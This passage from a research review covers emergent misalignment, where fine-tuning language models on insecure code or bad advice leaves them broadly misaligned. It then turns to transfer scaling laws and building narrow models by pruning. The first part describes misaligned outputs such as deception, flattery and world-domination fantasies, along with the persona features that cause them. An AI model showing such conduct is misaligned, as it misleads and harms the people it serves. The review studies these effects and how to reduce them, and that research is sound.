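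When the training data was reckless medical advice, the correlation with size rose to 0.90. All 12 models became significantly misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters, so 200 billion is not a general threshold. Some of this effect may be ordinary learning of the task, since the test sentences also concern safety and harm. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also found clear effects in small models, using the eight original questions. Four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time after training on bad medical, legal or security advice, and at most 0.5% of the time after training on good advice.

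### Conflicting results on size

Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) found the opposite tendency in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, where larger models were less misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein note that this correlation (0.63 in strength, p = 0.07) was not significant and that the study had only about a 49% chance of detecting such an effect. Every model in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect was also outside Dickson's size range. Both results could be right if fine-tuning on insecure code reliably misaligns only very large models. But neither study separates the effect of size from other differences between models, such as their pretraining data and safety training.

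Comparisons within one family avoid some of this problem. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave about 42% misaligned answers after training on medical data, while the 8-billion-parameter version gave 0–9%. Yet when Vetter and colleagues used medical data released by the same group, the slightly older Qwen2.5-7B gave 21%. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that misalignment increased steadily with size in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. That experiment repeatedly trained models on their own answers and measured compliance with harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence.

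Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets with the same procedure and found no clear relation between model size and emergent misalignment. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B. They trained each model on each dataset only once. No model was larger than 70 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether the pattern holds above 200 billion.

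### Learning the task before the misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found the last copy that did not differ significantly from its secure-code counterpart. On average, these copies had already learned 93% of the task. Stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs, 87% in the Llama-3.1-70B run, and 75% in the Qwen3-235B run.

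These figures probably overstate how well early stopping works. A real difference may not be statistically significant, and picking the latest copy that passes favours one that passed by luck. Early stopping may also leave some misalignment hidden. Under system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained version (52–53%) and well above the secure-code version (21–27%). Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code.

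In the medical experiment, stopping training early could not prevent misaligned conduct without losing much of the learning. Misalignment appeared after 39% of the learning on average, and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of what it would have learned.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, cast further doubt on early stopping. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or flattering advice in one domain, then measured how often the behaviour appeared in others. If p is the rate in the training domain and q the rate in another domain, then approximately

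Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For each pair of domains, most of the models fell near one line, with roughly the same α and β. Shorter training and lower learning rates mainly moved a model down the line, so they reduced the spread by weakening the trained behaviour itself.

The two findings can still be compatible. If α is −3 and β is 1, a model that shows the behaviour 99% of the time in its training domain shows it 25% of the time elsewhere. If training stops when the rate in the training domain is 90%, the rate elsewhere is only 4%. Most of the spread happens while the model gains its last few points of task performance, as in the insecure-code runs. One might expect α to be higher for more closely related domains, and the behaviour would then spread much earlier, as it did with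 medical advice.

### Which questions get misaligned answers

Even a badly misaligned model answers many questions normally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that predict which questions get misaligned answers, mainly in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters.

The overall level of misalignment depended mostly on how well the model had learned the narrow data. Models with lower training loss were generally more misaligned, and changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the data equally well but stayed clearly better aligned. The largest alignment advantage from changing the schedule was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions about harm.

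Zhang and colleagues could predict 20–50% of the variation in how aligned the model's answers would be after fine-tuning from the activations each question produced beforehand. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar directions. The more a question's original activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similar the shifts were. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity in a middle layer, but only 26% in the last layer.

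*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers measured how far 822 prompts lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the centre tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Bad advice rewritten as code caused much less misalignment than the same advice in ordinary conversation, which is closer to the test questions.

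### A broad trait as the easier update

The leading explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model a broad trait that makes the bad answers more likely. The pretraining text comes from careful, careless and malicious writers, and recognising which kind wrote a passage helps the model predict the next words. Fine-tuning can then fit thousands of insecure programs by strengthening one trait. To learn a narrower rule, such as hiding flaws in code but otherwise behaving well, the model would also have to learn when not to apply the trait, and a dataset of only insecure code contains no examples of that.

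A calculation shows why the context of a request matters. Suppose 1% of writers are malicious and leave unmentioned flaws in half their programs, while the others do so in 5%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds that its writer is malicious by ten, so after three flawed programs from the same writer, the odds are about 10 to 1. If the request is for a flawed program to use in a course, both kinds of writer will provide one, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning does not literally calculate these odds, but the example matches the result of the security-course control.

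Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, and every dataset caused broad misalignment. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, to find what had changed inside the model.

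One feature, the "toxic persona", had become more active in all the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such answers less frequent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so the model probably already represented the broader behaviour.

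The change is also easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a model trained on insecure code returned to a misalignment score of 0% after further training on 120 examples of secure code. This is more consistent with the insecure code having strengthened an existing trait than with it having taught the model many separate harmful behaviours.

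Nadaf tested whether the trait exists before fine-tuning by comparing how Qwen2.5-14B represented the same text when told that the speaker was reckless or cautious. Blocking the directions found by this comparison throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results show that the directions can cause misalignment. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment does not show that the model would learn a narrow rule if the broad trait were unavailable.

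### One trait or several

If a single trait were responsible, different datasets should change the model in the same direction. Li and colleagues found this for some datasets but not others. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine similarity between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice was 0.77, but between those for bad medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. They also found that when they told a model to act evil, its harmful answers did not depend on how far a prompt was from the training data, so fine-tuning is not equivalent to switching on an evil character.

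The resulting behaviour also varies. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Even when two fine-tuned models had identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions, they typically differed by 0.28 on at least one kind, about four times the measurement noise. Vetter and colleagues found several features that could each cause misalignment. In Gemma 2, one produced fantasies of world domination and another produced rigid views about gender.

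Some of the misalignment may not come from a malicious trait. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions caused some misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. A general loss of safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar effects in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

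The evidence best supports a looser version of the shared-trait account, in which pretraining provides several overlapping traits and the fine-tuning data determine which ones grow stronger. How far these traits spread may also depend on the context in which the model learns them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training models to behave badly only after a particular opening instruction. In all nine conditions tested, the bad behaviour spread further beyond that instruction when the researchers had first taught the model to respond to it with the model's usual behaviour.

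## Scaling laws for transfer and the effect of model size

Studies of emergent misalignment disagree about the effect of model size, partly because the models they compare also differ in pretraining data and safety training. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a series of models that differ only in size or amount of data. They then fit a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss from those quantities.

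Most scaling laws for transfer do not cover spillover to domains the model never trains on. This differs from how much pretraining helps a model that later trains on the target domain.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained transformers on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with transformers trained only on Python. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python, and a model of the same size trained from scratch needs D_E characters to reach the same loss. The *effective data transferred* is the difference:

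D_T = D_E − D_F.

When a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on English helped as much as adding roughly 300 million characters of Python, about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data.

When Python was scarce, the results followed a power law,

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. "Scarce" here means at most a tenth of the data a model of that size needs to come within about 1% of its best possible loss. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values are k = 1.9 × 10⁴, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. With 100 million parameters and 1 million characters of Python, this gives

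D_T = 1.9 × 10⁴ × (10⁶)^0.18 × (10⁸)^0.38 ≈ 250 million characters.

| Python for fine-tuning | D_T with 100 million parameters | D_T with 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 250 million | 600 million |
| 10 million characters | 380 million | 910 million |

Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, about as much as using a hundred times more Python would. Pretraining also matters less as the amount of Python grows. For the smaller model, D_T is 250 times D_F in the first row but only 38 times in the second. The law is only approximate for any single model. For the 40-million-parameter model, the law gives a D_T of about 470 times D_F, which is half the measured value.

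The loss curves show directly whether a larger model ends up better, unlike D_T, which compares models of the same size. With a small, fixed amount of Python data, models trained from scratch stopped improving as model size increased, while pretrained models kept improving.

### What the exponents may mean

Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mixture of text and code in languages other than Python. The exponent β stayed at 0.38, while k rose to 2.1 × 10⁵ and α fell to 0.096. They suggest that β depends only on the model's design and the target, and reflects how generally the model learns. They interpret α as a measure of how close the source is to the target, where a smaller value means they are closer.

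If α were zero, pretraining would be worth the same amount of Python data however much fine-tuning followed. The larger α is, the more the value of pretraining depends on the amount of target data. Closeness in this sense depends on direction, so English may help with Python more than the reverse. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) also found that transfer between domains was asymmetric. Accounting for this when choosing the mixture of training data lowered the average loss from 0.0799 to 0.0451 at one training budget.

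The interpretation of α and β is based on two pretraining mixtures and a single target. The law also fails for spillover, because it gives D_T = 0 when D_F = 0, although a model pretrained on text can predict some Python without any fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this problem by setting D_F to one character. They estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 would start with the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python. They call the estimate speculative because it extrapolates the fit a hundredfold in model size and 100,000-fold in data.

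Some of this apparent transfer could come from Python in the pretraining text. Without fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of that text. To test this explanation, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If the text had already contained 0.3% Python, the equivalent amount of from-scratch training data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. The original text must therefore have contained less than 0.3% Python, though a smaller amount could still explain part of the transfer.

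### When pretraining hinders

Pretraining made the smallest models worse when they had plenty of Python to train on. Models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch on more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could use. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*. They attribute it to pretraining leaving the weights at a poor starting point, from which a small model struggles to recover.

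The team used training settings chosen for learning English from scratch and did not test whether better settings would solve the problem. Larger models may also behave differently. Still, the result fits the general pattern that source data are more likely to do harm when target data are plentiful.

### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did so by fine-tuning 15 checkpoints of one model with 2.8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of pretraining. Each checkpoint trained on 10 to 1,100 tokens from one of five datasets. Barnett fitted the law

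loss = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E,

where p is the number of pretraining steps (about 2.1 million tokens each), f is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponents α and β are not the same quantities as in the law for D_T.

As p grows, the term A · p^−α shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches G · f^−β + E. The constant G, called the *transfer gap*, determines how much avoidable loss remains after unlimited pretraining. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce that loss.

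Barnett's largest gap was 2.570, for an encyclopedia of invented people in a fantasy world, and his smallest was 0.166, for recent mathematics papers. The table gives the losses that the fitted laws predict.

| Training | Fictional encyclopedia | Mathematics papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps, 100 fine-tuning tokens | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| Ten times more pretraining | 2.03 | 1.92 |
| Unlimited pretraining | 2.00 | 1.88 |
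| Ten times more fine-tuning data | 1.78 | 2.07 |

For the encyclopedia, 900 more fine-tuning tokens help more than unlimited pretraining, because pretraining cannot supply facts about people who do not exist. A developer should therefore collect more of the encyclopedia. More pretraining is the better choice for the mathematics papers. The pretraining corpus contained many earlier papers of the same kind, which probably explains the small gap.

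Another way to compare the two datasets is by how much fine-tuning data would lower the loss as much as ten times more pretraining. For the encyclopedia, increasing the data from 100 tokens to about 230 is enough. For the mathematics papers, the formula gives 38 million tokens, which is so far outside the tested range that it means only "an impractical amount". The datasets also differ in their other constants, but the gap alone has a large effect. If the encyclopedia had the gap of the mathematics papers and kept its other constants, it would need about 64,000 tokens.

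A small gap does not always mean two domains are close. The gap for the genome of a house cat was 0.548, less than half the 1.305 for a statistics textbook. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure to learn, so a model loses little if its pretraining didn't cover it. Barnett also speculates that larger models have smaller gaps, but tested only one size.

### Loss on one domain, loss on another

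Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, introduced laws that predict a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, applied the idea to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They pretrained over 120 networks, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on up to 2.3 million recordings. Some networks learned to predict six diagnoses, while others were *self-supervised*, learning without diagnoses by either filling in hidden heartbeats or matching segments from the same patient.

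Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 11 new tasks and fitted

ΔL_target ≈ K · (ΔL_source)^κ,

where ΔL is the loss minus the lowest loss that such a network could reach. The *transfer exponent* κ describes how far progress on the source carries over. Halving ΔL_source multiplies ΔL_target by 2^−κ. If κ is 1, ΔL_target also halves, but if κ is 0.05 it falls by only 3%.

The table shows κ for three of the tasks and the average over all 11. A ResNet is a network that detects local patterns in a signal.

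| Target | Transformer, diagnoses | Transformer, self-supervised | ResNet, diagnoses | ResNet, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural heart disease | 0.050 | 0.339 | 0.051 | 0.347 |
| Patient's sex | 0.075 | 0.384 | 0.050 | 0.383 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.401 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 0.128 | 0.466 | 0.133 | 0.270 |

Progress in self-supervised learning usually carried over better than progress in training on diagnoses. A network can predict six diagnoses while ignoring much of the signal, but it needs more of the signal to fill in heartbeats. The exact ratios are less reliable, because eight of the 44 fitted exponents are exactly 0.050, which suggests that the fitting procedure did not allow lower values. A higher κ also does not mean a better model. On one set of heart-rhythm diagnoses, the largest ResNet trained on diagnoses had a lower loss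 than the largest self-supervised one (0.131 compared with 0.172), despite a slightly lower κ.

Li and colleagues describe κ below 1 as diminishing returns, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe it as increasing returns. Both are correct, the first for percentage reductions and the second for absolute ones. Suppose K = 1 and κ = 0.5, and ΔL_source falls from 1 to 0.25. ΔL_target then falls from 1 to 0.5, so a 75% reduction on the source brings only a 50% reduction on the target. But reducing ΔL_source by the remaining 0.25 lowers ΔL_target by another 0.5, so each unit of reduction on the source produces a larger reduction on the target as ΔL_source approaches zero.

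Larger networks did better on many targets, but not all. For self-supervised transformers, the loss in predicting a patient's sex fell from 0.637 at the smallest sizes to 0.501 at the largest. For ResNets trained on diagnoses, the loss in predicting intensive care fell only from 0.203 to 0.201. On a task about the shape of the heart signal, transformers trained on diagnoses got worse above 10 million parameters.

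Li and colleagues also refitted the law for D_T, using transformers trained on diagnoses. The exponent for model size was negative in all six tasks they tried, so pretraining saved less data for larger models. The exponent for fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59 for three tasks close to the pretraining and 0.42 for a distant one, the reverse of the pattern Hernandez and colleagues proposed. These transformers had too little pretraining data for their size, which may explain the negative exponents. Even so, the values for text and Python are not general constants.

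### Spillover between kinds of text

Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on each target, so the heart study does not measure spillover in the strict sense. Brandfonbrener and colleagues pretrained 528 language models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on six datasets and measured each model's loss on the other datasets without training it on them.

Models trained on text with little or no code improved only slightly on code as they got better at English, and their loss on code was approaching a limit well above the loss achievable by training on code. This is consistent with the large D_T for Python, because pretraining on English can make Python much quicker to learn even if the model is poor at Python until it trains on some.

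In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find what determines the curve relating a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size had little or no effect, and replacing the transformer with a very different design had only a small effect. Two models trained on the same data to the same training loss should therefore have similar losses on other tasks, whatever their sizes.

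By this account, a larger model shows more transfer only because it gets further along the same curve. Size therefore helps more where the curve is steeper, and it adds little to transfer from English to code, where the curve is nearly flat. The finding concerns pretrained models' loss, so it may not hold for changes in behavior after fine-tuning.

### Lower loss without broader skill

A model's loss on a task can fall while its answers stay wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 5% and the most likely wrong answer 40%. If the probability of the right answer rises to 15%, the loss falls from 3.0 to 1.9, but the model still picks the wrong answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw this pattern in a model whose loss on a set of difficult science questions fell as predicted, while its accuracy never rose above chance.

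Loss is also an average over tokens, and most tokens may have little to do with the skill in question. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) cites a study by Isik and colleagues in which more pretraining data lowered the loss on translated text without consistently improving the translations. A model can get better at predicting common words and still mistranslate the words that most affect the meaning.

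### Examples from another domain in the prompt

A model can also use worked examples from another domain in its prompt, without further training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested this on 12 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They put solved problems from one reasoning benchmark into the prompt and asked a question from another.

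Such examples often made models with 3 to 7 billion parameters worse, and adding more examples did not reliably help. Models with 12 to 32 billion parameters mostly improved, and usually improved more with more examples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Google's Gemma 3 on object-ordering puzzles, compared with a prompt without examples.

| Source and selection of examples | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
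|---|---|---|---|
| Logical proofs, chosen by similar meaning | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| Chains of simple deductions, chosen by similar meaning | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| Chains of simple deductions, chosen by shared words | −19.7 | −9.0 | +6.3 |

Liu and colleagues propose that larger models learn the structure of the reasoning, while surface differences interfere with learning in smaller ones. The boundary is not sharp, and they describe the 12-billion-parameter model as unstable in places. The gains are largest on these puzzles, while on school mathematics problems, examples from logic benchmarks changed the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy by at most half a point.

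Because the baseline had no examples, part of the gain could come from seeing any careful worked solution. The experiment also measures how well a model uses examples in its prompt, not how training in one domain affects its performance in another. It is good evidence that larger models can make better use of unrelated examples, but only indirect evidence about transfer from training.

### Splitting a general model into specialists

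If larger models share more between domains, they should also gain more from training on all domains together. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Seto, Ablin and colleagues sorted web text into 16 clusters by subject, pretrained one model on all of it, then made 16 copies and continued training each on a single cluster.

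A token of shared training benefits all 16 future specialists, so splitting into specialists is worthwhile only once a token of specialised training improves its own cluster at least 16 times as much as a shared token improves the average cluster. Seto and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters and found that larger models needed more shared training to reach this point.

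A likely reason is that a larger model has the capacity to learn from all the domains for longer before it runs short of space. In a separate experiment, a network with 13 million parameters had to memorise two phone books with no entries in common. With a limited training budget, it did best when 20–40% of the training was shared. More shared training made it worse, because the two books together held more than one network of that size could store. This does not show that the domains help each other, and the estimate of when to split used the loss on only one of the 16 clusters.

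The specialists were not interchangeable. Seto and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on eight question-answering benchmarks, using either all 16 specialists or only two. After 10 billion tokens of shared training, average accuracy was 56.9% with all 16 specialists and 53.9% with two. After 120 billion tokens, it was 61.5% with all 16 and 59.6% with two.

### Does spillover grow with size?

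The other experiments on size fall into two groups, depending on whether researchers measured something inside the training domain or outside it.

| Training | What researchers measured | Trend as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Chess games | Inside: the board and the players' strength | Probes become slightly more accurate |
| Protein sequences | Inside: contacts and other properties | Contacts improve, but several other tasks level off |
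| Code in pretraining | Outside: language reasoning and mathematics | No consistent trend |
| Brackets before text | Outside: general benchmarks | Smaller gain at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion |
| RL on mathematics | Outside: code, science and zebra puzzles | Code and science barely improve, and larger models get worse at zebra puzzles |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Outside: general conduct | Studies conflict |

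Larger models usually represent the latent variables of their training domain more accurately, but the evidence does not show that spillover outside that domain generally grows with size. Two other effects, neither of which is spillover, do improve with size. Larger models make better use of pretraining when they are then trained on a related target, at least from text to Python, and they make better use of unrelated examples in a prompt.

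Developers can estimate how well a large model's pretraining will transfer to a target task by training small models on the same data and measuring how their loss on that task falls. No comparable method yet predicts how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning will spread in a larger model.

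## Building models that are narrow on purpose

Some developers want a model that does one job well and little else. One reason is efficiency, since a coding assistant that also knows Roman history uses memory for knowledge that programmers rarely need. Another is safety. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) suggests that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand. It also suggests that acting independently in the world takes many skills, so people may find it easier to keep control of a collection of narrow tools.

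Aguirre (2023, revised 2025) bases a policy on this idea in *Keep the Future Human*. The website version would allow narrow systems and passive question-answering tools but prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for specialisation for a different reason in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They consider general intelligence a flawed goal.

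Plans to build narrow models assume that a model can become strong at one task without first learning broader skills, and that a model trained for one task can do only that task. Both assumptions hold for only some systems.

### Skills that build on other skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the first assumption with an artificial task. Each input is a string of zeros and ones that begins with a few *control bits*, followed by *task bits*. Each control bit switches on one skill, and each skill has its own fixed set of task bits. The right answer is 1 if an odd number of that skill's task bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If several control bits are on, the answer depends on all their task bits together, which makes a composite skill. The network has to learn which bits belong to which skill.

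Suppose the task bits are 101101, skill A uses positions 1, 3 and 6, and skill B uses positions 2, 4 and 5.

| Skills switched on | Bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |

A network that can already do A and B only has to check whether their answers differ. Here they are the same, so the composite answer is 0. A network that has learned neither skill must find all six bits at once, because any five of them predict the answer no better than chance.

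The main experiment had 64 task bits and four skills of four bits each, so the composite used 16 bits. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple skills and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the composite alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though these networks saw composite examples five times as often.

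These successful networks had two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, only 19 of 40 networks learned the composite from the mixture, and they learned more slowly. Widening that layer to match the larger networks' number of weights did not help (16 of 40). This supports the explanation that the first layer computes the simple skills and the second combines them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the mixture also helped networks with only one hidden layer.

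The result is weaker evidence for general training than it first appears, because the extra data contained only the parts of the composite task. A developer who knew those parts could still train a fairly narrow network, but for most real tasks nobody has a list of the parts. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Karvonen's chess networks also learned to make legal moves from chess games alone.

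Language tasks may depend more on breadth. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, trained a model from random weights on instructions from a single domain. It never learned to produce basic language and scored almost zero. There may have been too little instruction data, so this does not prove that the model needed other subjects.

### Skills that share neurons

If a task needs broad training, a developer can train a general network and then *prune* it, removing the parts that the specialist model doesn't need. This isn't easy, because different skills can share neurons.

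Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of skills, each with three simple skills and their composite. They then tried to keep one composite and remove the other. For each neuron g, they calculated

s(g) = | average loss without g − average loss with g |

on the composite they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first.

Accuracy on the wanted composite fell quickly during pruning. Another 1,000 training steps could restore it, and because that is too few to learn the composite from scratch, part of the mechanism must have survived. But in many networks, further training could also partly restore the unwanted composite. Some neurons had high scores for skills in both families. This overlap varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted composite permanently.

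To separate the skills, they trained the network further on the wanted composite alone and added a penalty called *group lasso*:

loss + λ Σ_g √(Σ_i∈g θᵢ²),

where θᵢ are the weights attached to neuron g and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the squares of some weights add up to 25. If all these weights belong to one neuron, the penalty is √25 = 5. If two neurons share them equally, it is 2 × √12.5 = 7.1. The penalty therefore pushes the network to concentrate the skill in fewer neurons and shrink the rest towards zero. After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons without losing the wanted composite, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

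Skills that share neurons may still be separable. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for combinations of neurons that support one task but not another. In a network trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, they compared two tasks that need different computations. Removing individual neurons scored 0.00 on a measure of how selectively an edit damages each task, while removing learned combinations scored 0.47. A combination can involve every neuron, so removing it may disable a skill without shrinking the network.

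### Pruning compared with distillation

Another way to make a specialist is *distillation*, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Michaud and colleagues compared distillation with pruning as ways to make a network that recognises only the even digits in images of handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7% accurate.

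Each specialist had to reach 97% accuracy. For a given number of neurons, pruned networks needed fewer training examples than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. Of the three, only pruned networks could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

Michaud and colleagues then made models specialized for predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python. For a given size and loss, this took much less data than training from scratch or distilling from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Pruning and then retraining also seemed more efficient than using group lasso. The comparison leaves out the pretraining of the general model, so it applies only to developers who already have one. Michaud and colleagues also did not tune the training settings for each size, and they call the conclusion tentative.

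Carefully choosing which parts to prune made little difference. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half of the neurons and 20% of the dimensions that carry information between layers. After retraining, the carefully pruned model had a loss of about 1.3 and a randomly pruned one had 1.301. They take this as a sign that the model has no separate set of "Python neurons". A poor selection method may also have contributed. To save computing, they had estimated each part's importance from gradients. These estimates correlated strongly with the measured effect of removing a neuron (0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but barely with the effect of removing a dimension between layers (0.05).

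### Do specialists lose their other skills?

Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python specialists outside their own domains, so their results show that pruning can make a specialist efficiently, but not that the specialist is narrow.

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) measured some of what a model loses when it is specialized for coding. The starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 256 sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. Jha kept the experts that contributed most on a sample of 70% code and 30% general text. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests, and lower perplexity is better.

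| Experts kept | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 89.0% | 75.9% | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 89.6% | 72.8% | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| 25% | 78.7% | 65.9% | 5.5 | 30.9 |

With half its experts removed, the model wrote code almost as well as before but predicted general chat much worse. Its higher perplexity on chat does not show which general skills it lost, because perplexity is a poor measure of ability. When Jha kept a random half of the experts, perplexity on code improved to 4.8 but the HumanEval+ score fell to 31.1%.

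Keeping only the experts most specific to code also failed. Jha ranked experts by how much more they contributed to code than to general text, and the resulting model scored 20.1% on HumanEval+. The ranking had discarded experts that contribute heavily to every kind of text, which a coding model also needs.

Some of the loss was also easy to reverse. Jha retrained the smallest model on 1,863 of the original model's answers, without changing the remaining experts, and perplexity on general chat fell from 30.9 to 9.4. Some of the training prompts were general, so this result doesn't show whether coding practice alone restores other skills.

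How cleanly experts divide by subject depends on the model. In the same Qwen model, the 128 experts per layer chosen for code receive 81.3% of the router's weight on code, while those chosen for Wikipedia text receive only 38.0% of it (*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026)). *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) reports that in a model that spreads its work more evenly, the top eight experts for any two domains overlap by about 45%, so pruning for one domain affects the others.

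Translation specialists can be even smaller. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026) removed half the experts from GPT-OSS-20B, and the average translation score fell only from 0.942 to 0.930. The selection of experts, based on four languages, also worked for three others. But the paper tested only translation, so it doesn't show how much else these models can still do.

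Sasaki and colleagues tested other skills directly, after training models to forget everything except medicine. Their method minimises

λ · E[log p(x)] − (1 − λ) · E[log p(y)],

where x is text that the model generates itself and y is medical training data. The first term makes the model's predictions on its own text close to random, and the second preserves its medical answers. The table shows scores before and after this training.

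| Test | Score from guessing | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
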